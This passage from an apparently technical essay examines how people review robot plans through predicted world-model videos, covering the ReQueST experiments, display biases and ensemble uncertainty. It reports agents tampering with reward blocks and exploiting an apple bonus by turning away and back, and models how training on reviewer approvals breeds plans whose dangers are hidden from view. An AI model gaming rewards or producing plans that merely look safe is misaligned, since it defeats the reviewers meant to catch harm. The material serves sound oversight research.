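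The best setting for realism varied between tasks. In a car-racing video game, fully realistic clips worked best. A freer search produced incomprehensible sequences, so the researchers started each clip from a real recorded scene. An intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits. In a simple navigation task, the search succeeded only when it ignored realism.

In the navigation task, the agent had to cross a map to a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from real behaviour in training did not learn about the trap and failed 75% of the time.

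This test was much easier than finding a danger in a kitchen. The researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand, and each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, so the search never had to find a believable route to the trap. A reviewer of the pan plan, however, needs to see how the child could get in front of the robot.

Car racing was more realistic, because the dynamics model had to learn from images. ReQueST did better there than random sampling from the same model. Dropping the search for low predicted reward hurt performance more than dropping any other objective, because the car seldom left the road without it. In the navigation and digit tasks, ReQueST did no better than learning from real behaviour, and sometimes did worse, when the test conditions matched the training conditions. Searching seems most useful for finding dangers that are rare in ordinary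 experience.

The simulated users in these experiments took their labels from the true rewards, so they never misread a blurry image or overlooked a hazard. The results show what a search can achieve with a perfect reviewer.

### A test with real people

Rahtz and colleagues used ReQueST for their apple-collecting experiment, set in a 3D arena with three apples, one behind a gate. Twenty paid contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to record data for the dynamics model. Judging the predicted clips took another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor used the mouse to draw a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum when it came too close to a hazard. The first 500 curves covered random rollouts. The researchers then searched for 200 more rollouts, half with high predicted reward and half with low, and left out the uncertainty and novelty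 objectives.

In the first environment, the hazard was the open edge of the platform. The method greatly reduced falls, but the agent was less capable. It ate two apples on average, while the conventional agent ate all three.

The researchers also removed every recording in which a contractor had gone over the edge and repeated the whole process. Safety barely changed, even though the new dynamics model was trained without any falls. This is probably because contractors were told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, so it could learn from near misses. For the porcelain cup, which gives no such warning, the researchers suggest recording drops of plastic cups instead, in the hope that the model will generalise. Alternatively, the agent might stay safe by sticking closely to behaviour that people liked, but this fails if the hazard lies on the way to the goal.

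The second environment tested tampering. The distance between two red blocks on the floor determined a conventional agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode, and it hardly collected any apples. The agent trained on human judgements was the only one that could do the task, though it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas. Its reward came from people's judgements of predicted video, so moving the blocks did not increase it. This is good evidence that people can discourage tampering they can see. But the contractors already knew that the red blocks were off limits, and subtler tampering would not be so clearly marked.

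The predicted videos were often poor, and contractors had instructions to give a zero to any clip too blurry to follow. A zero is reasonable when scoring progress towards apples, but in a review of the pan plan it would mean treating an unreadable clip as harmless. A safety review should instead hold the plan until someone can see what happens. The contractors used the videos to teach the agent what to avoid, but Rahtz and colleagues concluded that their dynamics models were not accurate or coherent enough to confirm an agent's safety by running it inside them.

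### Later searches

In more recent work, Kazantzidis and colleagues looked for the important futures by letting a person drive around inside the world model instead. They compared this with ReQueST in the car-racing game, with real users for both. ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate each clip, so the user of its best version spent about four hours waiting for 75 clips. A person driving in the world model produced enough material in five minutes, including deliberate trips onto the grass.

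The person's clips were also more varied, scoring 25.6 on a measure of diversity against 14.4 for ReQueST's. The resulting agent seemed to drive better, although the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06), and it spent no less time on the grass. But asking users whether each clip was safe, as well as which clip they preferred, did keep the car off the grass. A human driver has the same limitation as a viewer with menus, because people head for the hazards they already know about.

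*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* searched for hazardous scenes instead of hazardous futures. It generated pairs of images and instructions, then had an AI model keep only those with a hazard and some ambiguity, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe. It left out plainly dangerous requests, like pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter could reject those without a video. This lets people focus on cases where watching the rollout can change the verdict.

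A search can also look for places where the world model itself is wrong. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated block-pushing task with 12,016 possible starting arrangements, of which each search could try 64. Their method used the differences between the model's predictions and the simulator's results to decide where to look next, partly by changing one feature of the worst cases so far. It found a severe prediction error in 35 of 64 runs, while random search found one in only 7. A standard optimisation method found one in 26 runs, which was not clearly worse than 35. In some Atari games, random search or a standard method did better than theirs.

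Extreme results from a search are partly due to luck, so Shi and colleagues retested some of them with fresh random seeds. The errors were still higher than with the default arrangement, but only modestly (1.31 against 1.19 on their scale). They also warn that a failure can be possible without being common.

A reviewer who sees only the worst case could easily stop every plan. Suppose a world model produces a frightening glitch in one of every 1,000 rollouts of a harmless plan. A search through 1,000 rollouts will find at least one such glitch about 63% of the time. The Gemini robotics team saw an object appear from nowhere in one of their videos, and a search for danger would pick out any glitch that looked like a child. The reviewer needs to know whether the event also happens in fresh rollouts and how often it occurs in random ones.

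### What happens when approvals become rewards

Developers may be tempted to train the agent on reviewers' verdicts by rewarding it whenever a person approves a predicted future. The agent would then learn to propose plans that people approve, and it would be rewarded for a future that looks safe even if the plan is unsafe.

Suppose 90% of the kitchen robot's plans are safe, and 8% are dangerous in a way the reviewer can see. The other 2% are dangerous, but the raised pan hides the child from the camera. The reviewer rejects all the visibly dangerous plans and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. Each round of training changes how common each kind of plan is, in proportion to how often the reviewer approves it.

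After one round, the visible dangers are gone and the share of dangerous plans has fallen from 10% to about 2%. But the reviewer, who caught 80% of dangerous plans in the first round, now catches none, because all the remaining dangers are hidden. The reviewer occasionally rejects a safe plan but never a hidden danger, so hidden dangers slowly become more common and make up about half of all plans after 75 rounds. This can happen even if the robot has no intention to deceive.

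These numbers are invented, but Rahtz and colleagues saw a harmless version of the problem. Their agent received a bonus whenever its predicted reward rose near an apple and then suddenly dropped, which normally meant that it had eaten the apple. The agent sometimes collected the bonus repeatedly without eating anything, by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away so that the apple left its view, and then turning back.

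As a partial defence, ReQueST searches for futures with high predicted reward and asks people to judge them. In the navigation task, this exposed the reward model's early mistake of giving high scores to an empty corner of the map. The defence works if the person can tell that the future is bad. But if the pan hides the child, the person will label the clip as good and reinforce the mistake.

Better world models would remove some misleading futures by making fewer wrong predictions, but they wouldn't help when an accurate prediction shows a misleading view. The model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) generates failures as well as successes, so that a robot training inside it doesn't rely on overly optimistic predictions. Even after further training on successes alone, the model produced realistic failures, such as a robot stopping short of its target.

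Training can tolerate some human error. When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted the answers, their method kept the car mostly on the road until about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. Two people who labelled the same 600 pairs of clips disagreed on only about 2% of the safety-critical pairs that both answered. However, both skipped 172 of the 600, partly because of glitches and ambiguous cases. The corrupted answers were chosen at random, whereas misleading futures would push everyone's answers in the same direction, so 15% is probably too high a limit for that kind of error.

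The mistakes can also spread beyond one agent. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, describes how human verdicts become training data for cheaper automated judges. In one system, people rate predicted videos, and an AI model trained on their ratings then rates a collection too large for anyone to watch. If the people missed the child behind the pan, the model will probably miss it too.

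### A separate model to pick the futures

One possible response is to take the choice away from the agent. A separate program would search for futures in which the agent's final plan goes wrong. Developers would reward the program for finding dangers that hold up in further tests, and never for getting a plan approved. The reviewer's verdict would decide whether the plan went ahead, but developers would not use it to train the agent. Some pressure to produce plans that look safe would remain if developers kept only the versions of the agent that passed review.

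A separate model does not necessarily predict better. *WAtcher* (2026) tested an automated checker that looks at a robot's predicted future before the robot acts. The checker's scores are balanced accuracies, which convert directly to J.

| What the checker saw | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|
| No predicted future | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| Future that the robot's system imagined while choosing its action | 76.5% | 0.53 |
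| Future from a separate world model | 78.4% | 0.57 |
| Future that the robot's system imagined for the exact action under review | 81.0% | 0.62 |

The checker did best with a future from the robot's own system, as long as that future followed from the action under review. Using a separate world model instead lowered J by 0.05. The difference is small, and the test did not include a robot that had learned to make its futures look safe. A separate model might well be worth the lost accuracy for such a robot.

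The benefit also depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. If each misses the child in 10% of dangerous cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the child in only 1%. If they learned from the same recordings, in which no child ran through a kitchen, they could both miss the same 10%. The separate program should therefore have different training data and preferably a different camera.

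## How pictures and animations of the future bias judgement

After a program chooses which future to show, the way it displays that future can still change the reviewer's verdict. *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays* (Hegarty, 2011) reviews many experiments in which people did much better with one display than with another that contained the same information. A reviewer might approve the pan plan after watching a video of it, but stop it after reading a list of the child's distance from the robot at each second, even if both describe the same future.

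Most of the evidence comes from naval displays, weather maps, traffic animations and mock trials. None of these experiments used rollouts from an AI agent, so applying their results to the kitchen robot is an extrapolation. Chi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did have people judge predicted robot videos, but they measured how often viewers were right and did not compare display styles. Parmar (2026) argues in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* that authoritative predictions from world models encourage people to trust them too much, but the paper's experiment tested models, not people.

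### Fast impressions and slower corrections

*Decision making with visualizations* (Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2018) sets out a framework with two ways of judging a display. Type 1 judgements are fast and automatic, and need little working memory, the small store that holds information while people think. Type 2 judgements are slow and deliberate, and need a lot of working memory. A viewer can use Type 2 thinking to correct a misleading first impression, but only with enough time, attention and knowledge.

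Hegarty describes how a viewer forms a judgement from a display. The visual system picks up features such as colour and shape. Attention follows both the viewer's goals and whatever stands out, so the viewer takes in some features and misses others. The viewer then applies knowledge of the display, including what it usually leaves out, and knowledge of the subject. A reviewer can go wrong at any of these steps, even when the danger is shown on the screen.

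A reviewer who watches a smooth ten-second video of the pan plan will probably get the quick impression that the robot crosses a clear floor and puts the pan down. It takes slower thought to ask about things the video doesn't show, such as what lies outside the frame. At a distance of 3 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 3.5 metres wide. A child running at 2 metres per second could get from just beyond the edge of the picture to its centre in less than a second. The reviewer should also ask what probability the model gave that future, because a clip of a clear floor looks the same at 98% as at 60%. Someone who has to watch dozens of clips will probably stop asking these questions.

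### Faith in realistic pictures

In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) describe their studies for the US Navy, in which they repeatedly found that people preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse. They call this misplaced faith in realism "naive realism" and trace it to the beliefs that seeing is easy, accurate and complete.

Distance judgements show why the belief in accuracy is wrong. In a perspective picture, widths and depths shrink at different rates. For a short stretch of floor at distance $d$ from the camera,

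$$\text{width on screen} \propto \frac{1}{d} \qquad\qquad \text{depth on screen} \propto \frac{1}{d^2}$$

When a patch of floor is twice as far from the camera, its width in the picture halves, but its depth shrinks to a quarter. Smallman and St. John found that people assume both shrink at the slower rate, so they underestimate depth, and the error grows with distance. The error appeared in 71% of line drawings by a large sample of psychology students, and even in an expert's diagrams in a textbook on perception. People rarely notice it in daily life because they judge distances well within arm's reach, where their own movements give them constant feedback.

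Suppose the reviewer of the pan plan judges depth correctly at 2 metres from the camera. At 4 metres, a short gap between the child and the robot along the camera's line of sight would look about half its true size. This could cause a false alarm if the child is standing still. But if the child is running towards the robot from the back of the kitchen, they would also seem to move at about half their true speed, and the reviewer might think there was still room to stop.

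Realistic pictures can also make objects harder to identify. Navy users were enthusiastic about miniature 3-D ships and aircraft, but they consistently did better with abstract military symbols in tests of naming, memory and visual search. Real aircraft look alike, whereas designers make symbols easy to tell apart. A 3-D picture also makes it hard to separate an aircraft's heading from its change in altitude. In one example, two aircraft appear to be heading the same way, but one is flying level to the south-east and the other is descending to the east. Similarly, a pan of boiling water in a kitchen can look much like a pan of cold water on video.

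The belief that we see everything in front of us is perhaps the most dangerous one for a reviewer. Smallman and St. John describe an experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin in which an experimenter asked a pedestrian for directions. Two men carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a different person took the experimenter's place behind it. Most pedestrians did not notice. In Smallman and St. John's own tests of busy naval displays, users sometimes detected changes at close to chance level even while actively watching, and they were overconfident about their ability to spot them. A reviewer watching the pan could similarly miss the child sliding off a chair.

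*Naïve Cartography* (Hegarty and colleagues, 2009) reports that people choosing weather maps, even forecasters, preferred displays that did not help them. If a developer asks reviewers which rollout display they like best, the reviewers may therefore choose one that does not help them.

Still, there are reasons to keep some realism. Smallman and St. John accept that it can matter in training firefighters, who have to learn to cope with smoke, heat and noise. They also note that users may want a realistic display in case the designer has removed something they need. This second reason is a strong one for a safety review, because a simplified picture of only the robot, the pan and the child would leave out a tea towel on a lit hob if nobody had thought to include towels. The reviewer probably needs a plain display for the known dangers and access to the full video to look for others.

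### What stands out on the screen

Salience is how strongly part of a picture stands out from its surroundings. Software can estimate it by comparing each area's colour, brightness and line direction with those of its neighbours. The most salient part of a picture is often not the most important one. In a video of the pan plan, the shiny pan and the moving arm might hold the reviewer's attention while a child in grey clothes stands up in a dark corner.

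Weather maps are a good test because they can show several kinds of information, only some of which is relevant to a given question. Hegarty, Canham and Fabrikant showed people maps with an arrow on them and asked whether it pointed in the direction of the wind. The answer depends on pressure, shown by lines called isobars, and not on temperature, shown by colours. Some maps emphasised pressure and others temperature. Participants did the task before and after learning how pressure drives the wind.

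The design of the map made no difference to accuracy before the lesson, but afterwards people did better with the maps that made pressure stand out. *Decision making with visualizations* shows that, when the arrow was over Utah, participants who had taken the lesson and were using these maps looked at the isobars around Utah and not at the legend or other regions. Salience therefore seems to help people who already know what matters. Even for them the benefit is uncertain, because an earlier experiment with similar maps found no effect on accuracy, with or without training.

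Highlighting part of a picture sometimes helps people who have no special training. Hegarty describes an experiment by Elizabeth Grant and Michael Spivey that used a puzzle in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that they meet there. People who solved the puzzle looked more often at the outline of the body. When the researchers animated that outline to make it stand out, more people solved the puzzle.

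A program could use this in the pan review by drawing a bright outline around the child and a line to the robot's path. But reviewers would also need to learn how to use the highlight, for example that the child's direction of movement matters more than their current distance. Hegarty warns that good design cannot make up for missing knowledge, and in one weather-prediction task novices stayed close to chance even with the best displays. A highlight could also draw attention away from anything the program has not marked. If the program recognises children but not wet floors, the reviewer may watch the outlined child and miss a puddle.

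### Motion and the feeling of knowing

Moving pictures can make people too sure of what will happen next. In *The Propensity Effect*, Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006) showed people road traffic scenarios, either as computer animations or as text with diagrams. Some participants saw normal traffic. Others saw a driver make an error, such as overtaking at the wrong moment, but not the result. A third group saw both the error and the serious accident that followed. The researchers asked how likely an accident was, and told those who had seen the crash to ignore it and judge from the moment of the error.

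People who had seen the crash could not fully ignore it and rated it as more predictable than people who had seen only the early part of the scenario. This hindsight bias was more than twice as large with animations as with text and diagrams. *Concerns raised about the use of computer animations in court* (Jarrett, 2006) reports that people whose animation stopped just before the crash rated a crash as more likely than any other group did, including the people who had watched it happen. The researchers called this the propensity effect. It occurred only with moving displays, and only when the judgement came close in time to the outcome.

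Roese and Vohs (2010), in *The Visualization Trap*, compare the confidence people get from watching an animation to the feeling of "just knowing" that a well-hit baseball will leave the park. They argue that people mistake the visual system's processing of motion for a considered prediction. This processing is fast and effortless, so it produces a Type 1 impression that feels like a Type 2 conclusion.

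The effect could push a reviewer in either direction. If a clip stops as the child runs towards the robot, a collision will feel inevitable, and the reviewer will probably stop the plan. That helps when the robot would have hit the child, but the reviewer will also stop plans in which the robot would have braked in time. If the motion raised a reviewer's hit rate from 75% to 85% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 20%, the reviewer would catch more dangers, but J would fall from 0.70 to 0.65.

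The opposite case is more worrying. An animation of a robot gliding smoothly towards the counter could make a safe arrival feel just as inevitable, so the reviewer might stop looking for what could interrupt it. This extrapolates further from the evidence, because Roese and Vohs say they tested the effect only for cars heading towards an accident.

Hindsight bias can affect how investigators judge a reviewer after an accident. When they replay the approved rollout, they will already know that the robot scalded the child, and an animation may convince them that any careful reviewer would have foreseen it. They could then blame the reviewer for missing a danger that was barely visible, and leave a poor display in use. Fessel and Roese (2011) discuss a possible explanation in *Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making*. An animation makes events clearer and easier to follow but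 hides gaps and uncertainty in the underlying data, and people can take that ease as a sign that the events were predictable.

Computer animations in court have similar problems, because someone has to fill in what the evidence leaves out. In one experiment, 238 students acting as mock jurors read the transcript of a fictitious trial and heard the defendant's testimony. Their odds of acquitting were about five times as high when an animation accompanied the testimony as when they had a static visual aid or none. For instance, if 20% would have acquitted without the animation, about 56% would have acquitted with it. The increase appeared whether or not the testimony fit the other evidence.

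But animation doesn't always persuade or mislead. In other mock trials, an animation affected verdicts about a plane crash but not about a car accident, perhaps because most people can already picture a car accident. When an animation agreed with the physical evidence, it made jurors' decisions more accurate. Mock jurors also assigned blame for an animated car crash very differently depending on the viewing angle. A world model that draws the kitchen from the robot's camera may therefore lead to different verdicts than one that draws it from the ceiling, even if both predictions are correct.

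### Picturing a single outcome

People can judge an outcome more likely simply because they have pictured it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although nobody had received new information about the candidates. Hirt and Markman (1995) note in *Multiple Explanation* that explaining how a hypothetical outcome might come about has the same effect.

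In a 1991 review of this research, Derek Koehler proposed that people temporarily treat an outcome as true in order to picture or explain it. They then interpret the evidence to fit that outcome and look less for evidence that doesn't fit, so they remain more confident in it afterwards.

A rollout shows viewers a future they would otherwise have to imagine. Roese and Vohs warn that an animation of one possibility makes others seem less likely, even if they are not. Suppose the reviewer would stop the pan plan if they thought the chance of the child walking into the path was above 1%. The true chance is 2%, so the reviewer should stop it. If a vivid clip of a clear floor lowers their estimate to 0.5%, they will let the plan go ahead. A clip of the child stepping in front of the robot would raise the estimate, perhaps to 20%, which is much too high but would still lead to the right decision.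 If the true chance were one in a million, the same clip could lead the reviewer to stop a plan that is safe enough.

This is a reason to be careful with any review that shows a single future, even one chosen by honestly searching for danger. The error comes from the viewer, so a more accurate prediction would not remove it, and a more vivid video might increase it.

### Displays and instructions that reduced the errors

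The largest measured improvement came from giving users a written record of changes so they didn't have to rely on visual memory. Smallman and St. John tested a tool called CHEX, which detected important changes on a naval display and listed them in a table beside it. CHEX cut response times by up to 80% and eliminated missed changes. They also compared it with an instant replay that users could run at high speed. Users did worse with replay than with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones. Many participants and specialists in display design had expected replay to help.

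For the pan plan, such a table could list the following events from one rollout:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.5 s | Child gets off the chair |
| 5.0 s | Child leaves the camera's view |
| 6.5 s | Child reappears 1.2 m from the robot |
| 7.0 s | Child is 0.4 m from the pan |

A reviewer can read this in a few seconds and then check the video at the times that look worrying. The table makes the danger explicit, and the second line also records what the video cannot show. Replay would probably do less harm here than on a naval display, because nothing new happens in a recorded clip while the reviewer rewinds it. It could still do harm if the reviewer was also watching a live robot. The table is only as reliable as the software that detects the events, and finding a child in generated video is harder than detecting events in the Navy tests, where the computer already held the data shown on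 the display.

Simplified pictures also did well. Smallman and St. John recommend caricatures, which keep the features that identify an object and remove the rest. They made caricatures by combining abstract military symbols with realistic icons, and the results were very successful in both performance and preference. Users may therefore accept a plainer display if it still looks familiar. A caricature of the kitchen could show the child as a simple figure with an arrow for their direction, and colour the pan according to the water's temperature.

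Another option is to give the reviewer still pictures. Roese and Vohs found no propensity effect when participants could page through stills of the same traffic scenes at their own pace. Hegarty reports a review by Barbara Tversky and colleagues that found animations no better than static displays for explaining how things work, because animations are often too fast or too complex. Students learned as well or better from a series of key frames. Students who could pause and rewind an animation still formed a wrong idea of how a machine worked.

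Stills taken at fixed intervals can miss important events. If the display shows one frame every two seconds, a child running at 2 metres per second moves 4 metres between frames, which is far enough to cross the robot's path unseen. The program should pick frames by events, such as the moment when the child is closest to the pan. The reviewer could then watch a short clip around each of those frames to see the motion.

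Some displays also let people see a relationship instead of working it out. Hegarty gives the example of a power plant in which four reservoirs must hold equal levels of fluid. If the display puts the four levels side by side, a difference shows up as a break in a straight line. If the levels are scattered around the screen, the operator has to read each one and compare them from memory. In the kitchen example, a graph of the distance between the child and the pan, with a line marking the minimum safe distance, would let the reviewer see when the child is too close without judging depth from the video.

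Instructions can reduce the bias that comes from picturing a single outcome. Hirt and Markman asked some people to explain one possible outcome and others to explain two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when it was not the opposite of the first, as long as people found it plausible. Roese and Vohs (2012), a review of hindsight bias, concludes that people become less biased when they consider other explanations for what happened. Before approving the pan plan, a reviewer could be required to describe one other way the next ten seconds might go. This takes more effort than watching another clip, but it makes the reviewer do some of the slower thinking that a smooth video discourages.

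The timing of such an instruction seems to matter. Telling mock jurors to guard against hindsight has mostly failed when done after the evidence. In an experiment that gave the warning before the evidence, hindsight bias fell significantly in both cases tested. A note about the camera's blind spots should therefore probably appear before the rollout starts, not in a box the reviewer ticks at the end.

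Developers would have to test these displays with actual rollouts, because the preferences of users and designers are a poor guide. Hegarty points out that many statisticians rejected pie charts during the 20th century, but experiments later showed that the charts work as well as divided bars for some tasks and better for others. *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents* (Calvillo and Gomes, 2010) used a task that would suit a test of rollout displays. The researchers told viewers that some of eight traffic animations contained accidents, and asked them to stop each animation once they were certain of an accident. With the pan plan, a developer could give one group of reviewers the video and another group the video with the distance graph, then compare how long before the collision each group stopped the robot and how often they stopped it unnecessarily.

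## Showing many futures and how much they differ

A single rollout of the pan plan doesn't show the alternatives or how far to trust it. Weather centres had the same problem with single forecasts, so they now run many and look at how much the results differ. A robot's software could do this too, but the differences may be too small to reflect the real uncertainty, and people often misread pictures of them.

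### How weather centres build an ensemble

Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, so a weather centre runs forecasts from a set of slightly different starting states that all fit the measurements. Many centres also vary the model or use several models, because the models are imperfect too. The forecasts together are called an ensemble, and each one is a member.

The Glossary of Meteorology defines *ensemble spread* as the average difference between the individual forecasts and their mean, and notes that people often use it to predict the size of the forecast error. Spread is usually calculated as a standard deviation. A forecaster can be fairly confident that tomorrow's temperature will be about 20°C if all 50 forecasts in an ensemble are within a degree of that, but much less confident if they range from 12°C to 28°C.

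The mean of an ensemble is usually a good single forecast, because the members' errors partly cancel. Its squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center often average several good models, and that these averages tend to beat even the best single model.

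A kitchen robot can have two kinds of ensemble, or set of predicted futures. Repeated rollouts of one world model differ because of chance events, such as whether a child gets up (aleatoric uncertainty). Predictions from separately trained networks differ because the training data was not enough to determine what happens next (epistemic uncertainty). A reviewer needs to know which kind is shown, because a single model trained without examples of children can produce 1,000 varied rollouts that all show an empty floor.

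### Checking the spread against the error

An ensemble is calibrated if the truth behaves like one more member. Suppose $M$ members and the truth all vary independently around the same centre with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean of the members then has a variance of $\sigma^2/M$, so the expected squared error of the mean is

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

Taking the square root gives the usual test:

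$$\text{typical error of the mean} = \text{spread} \times \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}$$

Suppose five networks predict where the child will be in five seconds, and their predictions have a spread of 2 metres. The typical error should be 2 × √1.2, or about 2.2 metres. If the typical error is actually 4 metres, the ensemble is overconfident, and the spread should have been about 3.7 metres.

The comparison needs many forecasts, because even with a calibrated ensemble and normally distributed errors, a single error of 4 metres or more would occur about 7% of the time. Engineers also have to check for a constant bias, which can look like overconfidence. If all five networks always placed the child about 3.3 metres too far to the left, that alone would raise the typical error from 2.2 metres to 4, and widening the spread would be the wrong fix.

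The rank histogram is a second test. For each forecast, software sorts the five predicted distances between the child and the pan from smallest to largest. The true distance can fall in one of six places: below all five, in one of the four gaps between them, or above all five. If the ensemble is calibrated, each place is equally likely. The table shows invented counts for 600 forecasts.

| Shape | Below all five | | | | | Above all five | Usual interpretation |
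|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Calibrated |
| U-shaped | 220 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 220 | Spread too small |
| Domed | 30 | 90 | 180 | 180 | 90 | 30 | Spread too large |
| Sloping | 200 | 150 | 110 | 70 | 45 | 25 | Predicted distances too large |

Even when the ensemble is perfectly calibrated and the histogram is flat, in one case out of six the child comes closer to the pan than any of the five networks predicted. A reviewer who treats the closest of the five predictions as the worst case will therefore often be wrong. With 50 networks, the child would come closer than every prediction in about one case out of 51.

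An ensemble can also pass both tests without being reliable. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) proves this for the comparison of spread and error, and shows in idealised experiments that the rank histogram can fail in the same way. For example, a model may exaggerate the difference between quiet and busy kitchens, which adds to its error. If its members also scatter too widely, the extra spread can match the extra error. Dirkson and Buehner warn that tuning the spread to pass such tests can make forecasts worse. They propose checking whether the forecasts have the right average and vary from case to case as much as reality does, and whether the members are as closely related to the truth as they are to each other.

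Opposite mistakes can also cancel out in an average. Suppose the expected error is 4 metres when the child sits still and 2 metres when the child moves, but the actual errors are 2 metres and 4 metres. If both situations are equally common, the average expected and actual squared errors match, even though the ensemble is overconfident whenever the child moves. Developers should therefore test dangerous situations separately.

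Calibration is also of little help in judging a single case. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that spread and error need not be closely correlated even in a perfect ensemble. They expect spread to be most useful when it is unusually large or small. Statistical correction may not help. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) found that it can correct the average size of the spread while losing differences between cases. A robot display that always gives a margin of 2 metres could be right on average and still never warn the reviewer about an unusual kitchen.

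### Disagreement among learned world models

Developers get a similar warning from learned models by training several networks on the same task and measuring how much their predictions differ. The networks typically start from different random settings or see the training data in a different order. When their predictions differ widely, a planner can lower the plan's score, cut the rollout short, or reject the action.

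Disagreement among a model's networks can be good at ranking its predictions by reliability. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a published world model that uses five prediction networks to model a four-legged robot. Over the first 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no correlation. Part of this correlation arises because both tend to grow with time, but disagreement still ranked errors better than step count did.

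The disagreement was far too small. If the model were calibrated, the truth would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time. Over those 100 steps it did so only 4.6% of the time, and the margin would have needed to be 31 times as wide to be calibrated. A kitchen display with the same flaw might show the child passing 1 metre from the pan, give or take 10 centimetres, when the margin should be about 3 metres.

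Singh traced part of the problem to how the software made long predictions. After every step, it averaged the five networks' predictions and fed the average back to all of them, which left little room for their predictions to diverge. When each network continued from its own prediction instead, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. The networks also shared most of their parameters. In models that Singh trained, using fully separate networks helped but did not solve the problem, with coverage of 48% compared with 42% for shared parameters.

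Widening the margin by a different amount at each horizon brought coverage close to 68%. But only 84% of outcomes then fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, so large errors were still about three times as common as a reviewer would expect from the display. In the kitchen, these large errors are the ones that can put a child under a pan.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

Networks can also agree when they are wrong. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it in a simulation. In familiar conditions, the networks' disagreement ranked their errors fairly well one step ahead, with a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by 15 steps.

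The researchers then changed the world partway through each run. The table shows error and disagreement relative to the same run without the change.

| Change | Prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| More friction between robot and block | 1.45 times as large | 1.07 times as large |
| Different lighting, same physics | Not a physical change | 1.13 times as large |

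An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in 2% of the runs with a slippery floor. Its J, the hit rate minus the false-positive rate, was therefore −0.03, slightly worse than guessing. A similar alarm in the kitchen might stay quiet when there is oil on the floor and go off when someone turns on a lamp.

The camera images contained evidence of the slippery floor, which a small classifier could often detect from the same processed images, but the prediction networks made little use of it. When the researchers replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, removing all visible motion, the error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. The training data contained only one level of friction, so it didn't train the networks to recognise another. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied set of networks would help. Training with several levels of friction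 would probably help, but only with changes in friction.

The difference between a prediction and what the camera recorded next was a better signal, and it roughly doubled on the slippery floor. But it is only available after the robot has started to move, so a robot could use it to stop halfway across the kitchen, but it can't help a reviewer who has to approve the plan beforehand.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found another problem with long rollouts in the type of world model used in Dreamer, an agent that learns from its own predicted futures. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, even though the prediction was still wrong. The model also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. The paper's explanation is that rollouts drift towards situations that are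 common in the training data, where the networks agree. For example, a rollout that starts with a child crawling under the table might turn into an ordinary empty kitchen after a few steps. A display should therefore show the highest disagreement at any point in the rollout, not only the value at the end.

This does not happen in every model. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement in their model kept growing over 50 steps, even as it became worse at ranking errors.

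Disagreement also seems to work best for familiar actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured disagreement among five networks that predicted the movements of a simulated running robot. Its correlation with prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from a trained controller, but only 0.03 when they were random. This is a serious weakness because planners tend to pick unfamiliar plans.

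*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to distrust the size of disagreement between models. It considers simple linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples. Training fixes the combinations of weights that affect the examples and leaves the rest at their random starting values. How much the models disagree on new inputs therefore depends on how widely the developer spread the starting values. Doubling that spread quadruples the variance between the models, even though what they learned from the examples is unchanged.

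Disagreement among the networks is a good reason to look at a plan more closely, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the plan is safe, especially if all the networks learned from the same recordings. Wang and colleagues warn that shared data can make different parts of a system fail together.

### How people read cones and tracks

Even a well-calibrated spread is useful only if people understand it. The best-known example of a spread that people misunderstand is the hurricane "cone of uncertainty", a white shape on a map that starts at the storm and widens along its predicted path.

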